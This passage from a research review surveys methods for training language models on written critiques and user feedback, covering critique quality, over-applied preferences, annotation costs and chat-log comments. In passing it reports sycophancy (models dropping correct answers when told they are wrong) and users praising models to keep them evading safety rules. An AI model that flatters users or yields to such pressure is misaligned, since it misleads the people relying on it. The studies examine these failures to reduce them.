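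Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, made a similar comparison on more social tasks. Their model, DITTO, learns to act as a person would, for example as a student, a customer or a character in a novel. As in self-distillation, it writes a response, receives a critique and writes another. Both sets of responses then go into one GRPO group. In the earlier example, with two of eight first answers right and all eight revisions right, the average reward is 0.625 and each revision has an advantage of 0.375 before scaling, so the revisions still provide a learning signal, though it is half as large as before.

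GPT-5-nano supplied the critiques and scores for every task except CoSER, where GPT-5.4 was the judge. The table compares DITTO with GRPO on the same data and includes GPT-5-nano's own results.

| Task | GPT-5-nano | Untrained | GRPO | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows what in a conversation (FanToM) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Beliefs about other people's beliefs (HiToM) | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
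| False beliefs (ToMi) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Playing literary characters (CoSER) | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Predicting a character's decision (LifeChoices) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Pursuing goals in conversation (Sotopia) | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Predicting a student's mistake (Mistakes) | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Writing a user's side of a chat (MirrorBench) | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
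| Writing a single user message (UserLLM) | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Recognising a person's style (TwinVoice) | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The untrained model already did better than GPT-5-nano on average, so DITTO's gains are unlikely to come from copying a stronger model. DITTO's lead over GRPO is moderate, averaging 4.8 points out of 100, and DITTO also had to generate a revision of every response. Each task had only 100 test items, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five points, and the smaller differences are weak evidence on their own.

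Sun and colleagues conclude that critiques help most on subjective tasks. LifeChoices and TwinVoice are subjective, but one of the three largest gains was on ToMi, a test of logic about what people in a story have seen. On CoSER, perhaps the most subjective task, DITTO did worse than GRPO. LifeChoices and TwinVoice are also multiple-choice tests with a recorded right answer, so their results are evidence that critiques can help a model predict people, but much weaker evidence that critiques improve open-ended conversation.

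The choice of method also seems to depend on the task. When Sun and colleagues applied versions of SDPO to Sotopia, most measures of performance collapsed, and adding GRPO only partly reversed the drop. SDPO relies on the model recognising its own mistakes once it has seen the feedback. An error message may make that easy, but a remark that the model sounded too theatrical applies to a whole conversation and may not show which tokens were at fault.

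### Tasks without an answer key

In mathematics and puzzles, a program can check the answer, which protects the model from bad critiques. If a critique misleads the model into a wrong revision, that revision earns no reward and training makes it less likely. Most questions about how to treat people have no such check. An AI judge would have to supply both the critique and the reward, and training would reinforce any mistake that affected both. Large gains on Knights and Knaves are strong evidence that a model can learn from written criticism, but they are therefore only weak evidence that the method would work for human values.

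Song and colleagues expect that real feedback will be noisy or subjective and will need filtering. Luo and colleagues tested a mild form of such feedback by having GPT-5-nano imitate comments from ordinary users. Training on these comments gave 32.8% accuracy on the mathematics tests, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer, so the informal comments kept about 70% of the improvement over the untrained model. However, the same model wrote both kinds of comment in one reply, so the imitation user comments were vague and chatty but drew on the same mathematical knowledge as the reviewer comments. In their survey of September 2026, Tayal and colleagues expect the difficulty to shift from generating feedback to verifying it.

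A model can also get better at social tasks without acquiring better values. In one Sotopia scenario, the model has to sell something for at least $17.30 to a buyer who says he can't pay that much today. The critique faults the model for not finding tactics to turn his refusal into an agreement, and also recommends warmer, less dismissive language. A model that learns from both criticisms becomes a more pleasant and effective negotiator, but whether this benefits the buyer depends on whether he should make the purchase.

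The result most directly relevant to alignment is that the model became worse at keeping secrets as GRPO training went on. Sotopia gives each character private information and scores whether the character avoids revealing it, but success at other goals could make up for a leak in the combined score. DITTO kept secrets better throughout training. Critiques could identify a leak as a separate fault even when the overall score was good. A developer who knew about the problem could instead give secrecy more weight in the score, but Sun and colleagues did not test whether that would work as well. The advantage of written feedback would be clearest for faults that nobody had thought to include in the score.

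## When models ignore or overapply feedback

A model can fail to use a critique even when the critic knows the correct answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model sees the correct answer, and sometimes a worked solution, and writes feedback that doesn't give the answer away. The solver then tries again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt. This repeats for up to 10 rounds. The nine tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and long multiplication.

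### Resistance to good feedback

The researchers compared three levels of feedback: a statement only that the answer was wrong, the solver's own analysis of its mistake after seeing the correct answer, and an analysis by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Detailed feedback helped a lot. With GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 points (eight of the 30 problems) more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points.

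All the solvers still levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback. The best ended 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right by its fourth attempt, even without reading the feedback. When Maverick was told only whether its answers were right, its accuracy was still 85.9% after 10 rounds. On other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

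They then had another OpenAI model, o4-mini, sort the questions that two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the task, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. However, "resistance" here can include inability. In base-16 multiplication, the feedback could contain all the intermediate products, yet no model exceeded 20% accuracy. A model that can't add reliably in base 16 would fail even if it accepted every correction.

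Several obvious explanations did not hold up:

- Solvers that were more confident in their first answers were not consistently harder to correct.
- Familiar subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, were no more resistant than obscure ones.
- Six-digit multiplication improved more with feedback than five-digit multiplication, so longer reasoning was not the cause.
- Three Llama models mostly failed on different questions, so the questions themselves were not to blame.

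*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) suggests another cause, at least for small models. It tested six of them as agents that call software tools. After a call failed and returned an error message, the models became more likely to write the same call again. They repeated it token for token on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the prompt, regardless of the error message's content. If larger models also copy their mistakes, leaving the first answer out of the prompt, as LLF does, may be safer than asking for an edit, as ILF does.

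Resistance to feedback matters for training because both methods learn from revisions. If the model ignores a comment, its revision repeats the fault, and the model learns nothing about that fault from the resulting LLF pair.

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies that leave the weights unchanged. Making the solver's answers more random in each round helped little. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those the solver had already tried worked better, but accuracy remained below the ceiling. On multiple-choice questions, the second remedy works partly by elimination, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the solver used the feedback better.

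Training can help models use feedback better. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook et al., 2026) first tested GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models on hard problems with several rounds of feedback. GPT-5 generally gained the most, but many problems remained unsolved. The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations about mathematics in which a teacher knew the solution and the student earned a reward for eventually reaching it. After this training, the model's average accuracy with a teacher's help rose from 31.9% to 38.9% across abstract puzzles, programming and linguistics. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts made no difference. Two-thirds of the gain came from linguistics, so the benefit elsewhere was modest.

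The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and hard problems may exaggerate the difficulty. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model repaired 70% of faulty responses without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. But more detailed feedback doesn't always help. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved more puzzles as feedback became more informative under two prompting styles, and fewer under a third.

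### When a comment spreads too far

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Be briefer in emails." A developer collects requests for emails, has the model shorten its answers, and trains it on the shorter versions. Because none of the training examples shows a case where a long answer was right, the model may well learn to be brief everywhere, and give a two-line reply to someone who wants a careful explanation of a mortgage.

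Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, designed a method called Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO) to supply the missing examples. GPT-4 takes a single comment and lists categories of prompts where it might apply. For each category it writes some prompts that the comment covers and some that only look related. A third set comes from an existing collection of unrelated prompts. For the comment about emails, the data might look like this:

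| Set | Example prompt | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Write an email asking my landlord to fix the heating." | Prefer a shorter revision to its first answer |
| Near scope | "Explain how email encryption works." | Keep its original answer |
| Out of scope | "What causes the tides?" | Keep its original answer |

The model in training writes all the answers and revisions itself. The loss has one term for each set:

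loss = DPO(in scope) + λ1 · imitation(out of scope) + λ2 · imitation(near scope)

Each imitation term is −log π(y|x), where y is the original model's answer to prompt x. λ1 and λ2 set how strongly training preserves the old behaviour.

Stephan and colleagues also derive what DPO would learn if it fitted such pairs perfectly. If π− is the model without the comment and π+ the model revising with it, the result, slightly rearranged, is

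π*(y|x) ∝ π−(y|x) · [π+(y|x) / π−(y|x)]^(1/β)

With β at 1, the trained model behaves exactly as the original model did with the comment in its prompt. A smaller β exaggerates the comment's effect. If the comment raises the chance of a short reply from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 98% when β is 0.1, the value LLF uses. Real training normally stops long before this point, and the derivation treats first answers and revisions as independent samples. The formula still shows how training can make a model follow a mild comment too rigidly, even on prompts where the comment applies.

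The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 100 comments, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4. In the table, the first score measures how much better the model follows a comment where it applies, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changes where the comment doesn't apply, so 0 is ideal. The combined score weights the two equally.

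| Method | Where the comment applies | Change elsewhere | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on revisions | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning on revisions and unchanged answers | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

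Compared with putting the comment in the prompt, C3PO reduced unwanted changes by 70% but lost 17% of the intended effect. DPO without the protective terms performed worst. LLF could also cause unwanted changes, because it trains on similar pairs with no examples of answers that should stay the same. The risk is smaller for LLF because its prompts are varied and each response gets its own comment.

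GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts and judged most of the results, so the scores partly reflect how well Mistral learned to match GPT-4's judgments about where a comment applies. A user who asks for brief emails may or may not want brief text messages too, and generating more data can't settle that. Stephan and colleagues also added together the weight changes from training on two comments separately. This worked almost as well as training on each comment alone, but they tried only 10 pairs.

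Later research has mostly studied preferences that an assistant stores and rereads in its prompt. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models invented user profiles with preferences such as a humorous tone or frequent emojis, then asked for formal messages, for instance to a tax official. Three annotators had agreed on which preferences suited each message. The table shows how often four models applied the preferences, with an ordinary prompt and with one that asked the model to apply only suitable ones.

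| Model | Unsuitable, ordinary prompt | Unsuitable, selective prompt | Suitable, ordinary prompt | Suitable, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

A simple instruction removed much of the problem with little downside, though even in the best result the model still applied about one in eight unsuitable preferences. Turning on reasoning without the instruction made two model families apply more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) adds the problem of repetition, where an assistant keeps using a preference it has already applied several times.

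Models can often identify a preference as unsuitable but still apply it when they write. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 only to judge which preferences in BenchPreS applied, and it correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. When it wrote the messages, those preferences showed up strongly, with an average leakage score of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Just stating in the prompt that an answer would follow made the model more likely to judge that preferences applied.

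Jang and colleagues reduced the leakage score to 1.06 by having the model make the decisions in a separate call, then giving it those decisions as it wrote. On a second benchmark, the score fell only from 8.30 to 5.23. Developers could build training data the same way, using one call to decide whether a comment applies to a prompt and a second to revise the answer only if it does.

### Missed and invented faults

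Even a model that applies every comment in the right place needs the comments to be correct. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, using CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the researchers knew which faults to look for. Contractors also rated critiques of these programs, and the researchers used the ratings to train a reward model for PPO.

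CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. ChatGPT without the special training also caught substantially more than the reviewers. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

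But both models invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real fault, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each program and chose among them using the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage criticised. Changing the bonus can reduce either missed bugs or invented ones, but increases the other, and the researchers don't know which balance would produce the best training data. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts produced critiques that were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, but this required human time.

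CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a second annotator read the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second annotators lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. This suggests that human ratings miss faults that a model can find. But the comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a persuasive critique may have swayed some annotators. For about three-quarters of the flagged answers, the rating did not change substantially.

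Critic models help least on the tasks where people most need help. On difficult competition programming problems, critiques from an early version of one critic did not significantly help contractors tell correct programs from faulty ones.

Access to the right answer reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, bad feedback accounted for up to 30.8% of the remaining failures, even though GPT-4.1 mini, which gave the feedback, had the correct answers. On one legal question, it repeatedly gave feedback that an insurer's duty to pay depended on the customer's premiums, although the correct answer assumed that it did not.

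*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) reports critics that held on to their own wrong answers in the same way. Making the critic restate the correct answer and give a verdict before explaining anything produced noticeably better critiques. *CriticAL* (2024), a system for criticising statistical models, ties each objection to a summary statistic that a program can check against the data. This prevents many invented faults but works only for measurable ones. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model criticising itself also cannot supply knowledge that it lacks.

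### False critiques and wrong labels

Unlike a wrong comparison label, a wrong critique can argue persuasively for its false claim. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) measured how much such an argument adds to the claim's influence on a model that reads it. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered multiple-choice questions that it otherwise got wrong about 1% of the time. Each prompt contained a note naming a wrong option, sometimes followed by a false argument that Claude Opus 5.5 had made as convincing as possible.

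The bare note raised the error rate to 21.7% in its most harmful position. With the argument attached, the error rate ranged from 40.4% to 67.2%, depending on where the note was in the prompt. Showing the model its own correct reasoning before the note removed most of the bare note's effect, but only about half of the argument's. Showing the model its earlier work also made it less likely to accept useful corrections. When its first answer was wrong, a bare note with the right answer fixed 80% of the errors if the model couldn't see its first answer, but only 23% if it could.

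Ni did not train the model, so these results are only indirect evidence about training data. A wrong comparison label reverses the order of two existing responses, and enough correct labels can outweigh it. A persuasive false critique can make the model write a new wrong answer, which LLF would then store as the preferred one. Each false critique could therefore do more damage than a wrong label. But people can check the reasons a critique gives, and developers can test the revision before using it. A fair comparison would train copies of one model on equal numbers of preference pairs, with 10% of the labels reversed in one set and 10% of the critiques false in the other. Mistakes that all critics share would be worse in both sets because they break the assumption that feedback is unbiased.

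Making models less resistant to feedback can make them more likely to overapply it. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether training models to accept corrections might also encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of the wrong ones.

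*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can make a model ignore good evidence. It therefore measures separately how often a model gives up a correct answer without new information and how often it corrects a wrong one when given evidence. *ReCrit* (2026) makes a similar distinction in reinforcement learning, treating justified corrections and needless changes of answer as different outcomes.

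The wording of a critique may also help a model keep its correct answers. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked whether it was sure, and none when given a critique of its reasoning that didn't hint that the answer was wrong. With 20 cases, this is only suggestive.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) is the broadest test of remedies, covering 23 models. Most of the interventions made models harder to mislead but also harder to correct, or the reverse. Asking models to reason before answering made them both harder to mislead (by 7.2 points) and easier to correct (by 9.6 points), but only in subjects where they could work out the answer. It made no clear difference where they had to recall a fact. Many human preferences are more like facts to be recalled, because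 a model can't deduce how much detail a particular person wants. Reasoning would therefore offer little protection against a critic who is wrong about what people prefer.

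## Written feedback from paid annotators and chatbot users

Developers can collect evidence of what people prefer by paying annotators to write comments or by searching chat logs for comments that users make anyway. Paid annotators give more careful, detailed explanations than most users do, but they have to guess what the user wanted.

### Different people for comments and edits

NVIDIA paid for written feedback on a much larger scale than the $40,000 ILF summarisation study. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries through two contractors. The dataset has comments on 81,642 responses to real users' prompts, including science questions, programming tasks and prompts in 13 languages other than English.

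Each comment starts with a verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful", and explains it in 2 to 10 sentences. Comments average 438 characters. Three to five people commented on each response, and those who worked on science or programming needed a relevant degree or work experience. Wang and colleagues kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most. They dropped the response if even those three verdicts differed widely, because such disagreement usually meant someone had missed something important.

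A separate group of annotators then edited 14,461 of the responses to address the comments. At first, many of these editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The researchers inspected the disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors. The bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. These results are a practical argument for collecting critiques, since people who only have to describe a serious fault have less reason to overlook it than people who have to fix it.

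### Benchmark gains from comments and from labels

Wang and colleagues trained two models from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, one to write comments and one to edit responses. When a user asks a question, a third model drafts an answer. The feedback model writes 10 comments on the draft, and the edit model rewrites it using up to three comments that identify room for improvement. In LLF, by contrast, developers can discard the feedback model after training.

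The same group also gathered 40,476 ordinary preference comparisons on prompts and responses from the same collection, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Annotators marked which response was better and by how much, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons, without the justifications, and used it for reinforcement learning on Llama-3.3-70B.

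AI judges grade the responses on all three benchmarks in the table. AlpacaEval has the easiest prompts and Arena Hard the hardest. Nemotron is NVIDIA's version of an earlier Llama model.

| System | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.0 | 8.29 | 62.4 |
| Llama with comments and edits | 36.9 | 9.07 | 74.8 |
| Llama after reinforcement learning on comparisons | – | 9.24 | 87.0 |
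| Nemotron-70B | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Nemotron with comments and edits | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 |
| The same, with a simpler edit model | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |
| The same simpler edit model, without comments | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |

Llama's Arena Hard score rose 24.6 points with the comparisons and 12.4 with the comments and edits. The model trained on comparisons also answers directly, while the other system takes about twice as long to respond. Both projects started from the same model and drew on the same responses, so the two kinds of annotation are unusually well matched. But the training methods differed, and the result depends on which comparisons the reward model learned from. When the reward model was trained only on the 8,063 comparisons in languages other than English, Llama scored just 69.8.

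The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of the comments. The comments improved the score on the hardest prompts by 1.9 points, but each score has a margin of error of about 1.5. On the easiest prompts, the edit model did better without them.

Wang and colleagues got their best results by generating eight drafts with 16 useful comments on each and using a reward model to choose the final answer. This raised Nemotron's Arena Hard score to 92.7. Human annotators judged 16 of this version's answers better than Nemotron's, 7 worse and 21 about the same. If the system made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

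The group also trained models to imitate the full system's answers, so that users would not need the extra steps. Nemotron's score on Arena Hard rose from 85.0 to 88.4, and Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 62.4 to 88.8. But Llama learned from edited versions of Nemotron's drafts, so the stronger model may account for much of Llama's gain.

The sister dataset has an agreement score (weighted kappa) of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues calculated it after removing the annotations that disagreed most, so it reflects the cleaned data more than how often people agree.

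### How many comparisons a critique must be worth

A critique pays for itself if it improves the model as much as the comparisons that the same money would have bought. The break-even number of comparisons is

k = (t_critique × p_critique) / (t_comparison × p_comparison)

where t is the time for one item and p is the hourly pay. At equal pay, only the times matter. Few studies report them, and the published figures vary widely.

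| Study | Time for a preference judgment | Time for the feedback | k at equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues, summaries | 61.5 s | 182.5 s, written separately | 3.0 |
| *PERSONAJUDGE*, helpfulness | 57.4 s | 275.3 s, spoken afterwards | 4.8 |
| *PERSONAJUDGE*, harmlessness | 56.2 s | 308.5 s, spoken afterwards | 5.5 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, long answers | 419 s | 36 s extra | 0.09 |

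In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items per dataset and then explained their reasoning aloud. Speaking is usually faster than typing, but these explanations covered the conversation, the response and the judgment, much more than a short critique needs. The 36-second figure comes from *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), in which annotators marked the passages they liked or disliked in two responses while comparing them.

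The only wage reported here is the $18 an hour that *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) paid annotators. The study's 2,000 rankings and 4,000 ratings cost $1,000, or about 17 cents each. If the annotators whom Scheurer and colleagues timed on summaries had earned the same wage, a comparison would have cost 31 cents and a critique 91 cents. Assuming also that critics had to earn 50% more because the work needs better writers, a critique would have cost $1.37 and had to be worth 4.5 comparisons to justify its cost.

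Short comments can take less time. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 annotators spent a median of 82.3 seconds per item, and their comments averaged 56.5 characters. The study doesn't report a time for comparisons, but if each took 61.5 seconds, as for the summaries, a comment would have to be worth 1.3 comparisons to break even.

Longer material also lowers the break-even number, because annotators then spend most of their time reading in either task. Wang and colleagues report neither times nor pay for HelpSteer3, so the number can only be estimated roughly. Suppose people read 240 words a minute, write 30, and need no extra time to think or check facts. At the datasets' average lengths, a comparison with a short justification would take about 5 minutes, and comments on both responses would take about 9. Each comment would then have to be worth only 0.9 comparisons to break even.

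### Critiques that added 9% to the cost

CH-Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of their annotators' extra time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of a set of difficult questions about long documents. Annotators marked about five passages per answer on average, and disliked nearly all of them. For each passage, they ticked reasons from a list and could add a comment. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a new version of the answer, which became the preferred response in a pair with the previous version.

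Four people judged the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts. The model trained on these stepwise revisions had an Elo rating of 1,634 and the model trained on comparisons had 1,465, so the first should win about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points. A model trained on only as many stepwise pairs as there were comparisons scored 1,620, so a larger training set doesn't explain the result.

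This experiment fills a gap in the evidence for LLF. The model in training wrote the answers in both kinds of pair, so on-policy data cannot explain the difference. The main missing control is a model that revises its answers without annotations. The revision methods also added a round of fine-tuning on the revised answers, although this had no benefit by itself.

The 9% figure needs some caution. Annotators ticked about 40 reasons for each pair of answers, which would be hard to do in 36 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two long answers already requires most of the same thinking. If so, marking passages may partly replace the work of deciding which answer is better. But the timings come from only a few annotators, and a longer trial might find a larger increase in time.

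### Comments hidden in conversations

Users often comment on a chatbot's answers without being asked. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for such comments in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations. One of the researchers read 300 conversations with more than one exchange. Excluding offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 comments.

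| Kind of comment | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted a summary of the file." | 37 |
| Asks for something missing | "Which of the two files is that from?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, I meant the second file." | 18 |
| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

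To find more comments, the researchers gave an open model, Mixtral, a description of these five kinds and a whole conversation. Mixtral copied any passage that contained feedback and labeled its kind. A program then checked that the passage appeared in one of the user's messages. This produced 173,859 comments from 115,312 conversations.

In the conversations the researchers had read themselves, only 43% of the passages Mixtral extracted were real feedback, and it caught 58% of the real cases. Some of its mistakes were debatable, such as treating a new question as a request for missing information.

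Don-Yehiya and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of cases. But the original models had no chat training, so almost any good conversations would have helped. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen chats instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% when they trained it on praised answers. Adding criticised answers as negative examples raised the 78% to 79%. The researchers used the comments only to sort answers into good and bad, so these results provide little evidence about the value of the comments' content.

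*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) applied the same kind of training to Vicuna-7B, which had already been trained for chat. The model's MT-Bench score barely changed, but its score on WildBench, which has harder and more detailed requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the source of the training chats.

### When a comment applies to one user

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of a comment helps. They took 20,000 answers that users had criticised and had GPT-4o mini write better ones, either from the original request alone or from the request, the first answer and the user's comment. They then trained small models to give the new answers in response to the original requests.

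| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, no comment | MT-Bench, comment | WildBench, no comment | WildBench, comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the comments improved MT-Bench results in three of four cases but worsened WildBench results in every case. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the comments to guess at what users wanted but hadn't said, which is harmful when a request is already clear.

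Suppose a user uploads two files and asks for a summary of "the file". The assistant summarises the first, the user comments that they meant the second, and a stronger model writes a summary of the second. Training on the original request and the new summary teaches the model to prefer second files. The user's comment was accurate, but it described what one person wanted on one occasion. ILF and LLF also remove the comment from the final training prompt, so either method could have this problem if it used such comments. A developer could avoid it by keeping the comment in the prompt, or by training the model to ask which file the user means.

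Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend returned to the subject in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each comment from a set of real chats should apply to everyone who makes the same request, and it judged that only 47.9% should. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the comment is useful for answering that user, but other people who ask for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one.

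The researchers then compared revisions made with and without comments. In one test, Gemini made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, using a different kind of error for each version, and wrote comments explaining how to fix them. For instance, it changed a database command to delete every user instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini repaired 86.3% of the 2,000 faulty versions when asked simply to improve them, and 95.6% when also given the comments. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%. With the comments from real chats that had passed the filter, the gains were 19 and 27 percentage points.

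Less informative comments helped less. In a smaller sample, telling Qwen only that its answer was wrong added 10 points, describing the problem added 17, and explaining the solution added 32. Much of the small model's gain therefore came from comments that supplied a solution it could not produce itself.

The study also questions earlier negative results, because AI judges may have undervalued user feedback. The researchers selected real chats where only the revision based on the comment had fixed the problem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the comment, it chose that revision in 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. However, judgments of whether a revision fixed the problem in real chats agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors).

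The 2026 study doesn't fully answer Liu and colleagues, because it tested revisions of the answers users had criticised and trained no models. A comment that improves the answer it addresses may still be a poor guide to answering the next user's request.

### Who comments and who stays silent

Most conversations contain no comment. Even counting Mixtral's false positives, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in only 12% of the million conversations, largely because two-thirds were too short to include any. A user who doesn't comment may be satisfied, may have given up, or may not have noticed that the answer was wrong. Comments are therefore particularly unreliable for finding mistakes that users lack the knowledge to spot.

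When some groups of users comment more often than others, a minority's preference can also make up most of the data. Suppose that 90% of users like long answers and 10% want shorter ones. If 2% of the first group and 20% of the second leave comments, 53% of the comments will ask for shorter answers. A developer who knew these rates could weight the comments to correct for them, but weighting can't correct for groups that never comment.

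Praise is rare, and Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average. In the LMSYS chats, many users were trying to get around a model's safety rules and praised it to encourage it to continue. Training a model to repeat praised answers would reward it for giving in to these users.

The people in these chats are also unusual. LMSYS collected many of its conversations on a website where people go to test and compare models, and WildChat offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the chats. Liu and colleagues compared the prompts that drew comments with other prompts, but they didn't compare the people who commented with those who didn't, so we can't tell from these studies whether commenters differ from other users in age, education or what they want from a chatbot.

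Paid annotators have to comment on every response they are assigned, including those that users might not comment on. But their comments reflect their own preferences and those of the company that instructs them, rather than users' preferences. In HelpSteer3, 57% of the comments on general questions came from the United States, while 44% of the edits came from Mexico. NVIDIA also encouraged annotators to check whether programs had enough explanatory comments and followed Google's style guides, so a model trained on this feedback learns those standards too.

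Quality control can remove minority views along with mistakes. If a fifth of annotators hold a different view from the rest and five people comment on a response, the three who agree most will hold the minority view only 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues had good reason to discard outliers, because their inspections suggested that these were usually wrong. That reasoning works for factual errors in science answers but is much weaker for questions of taste or values.

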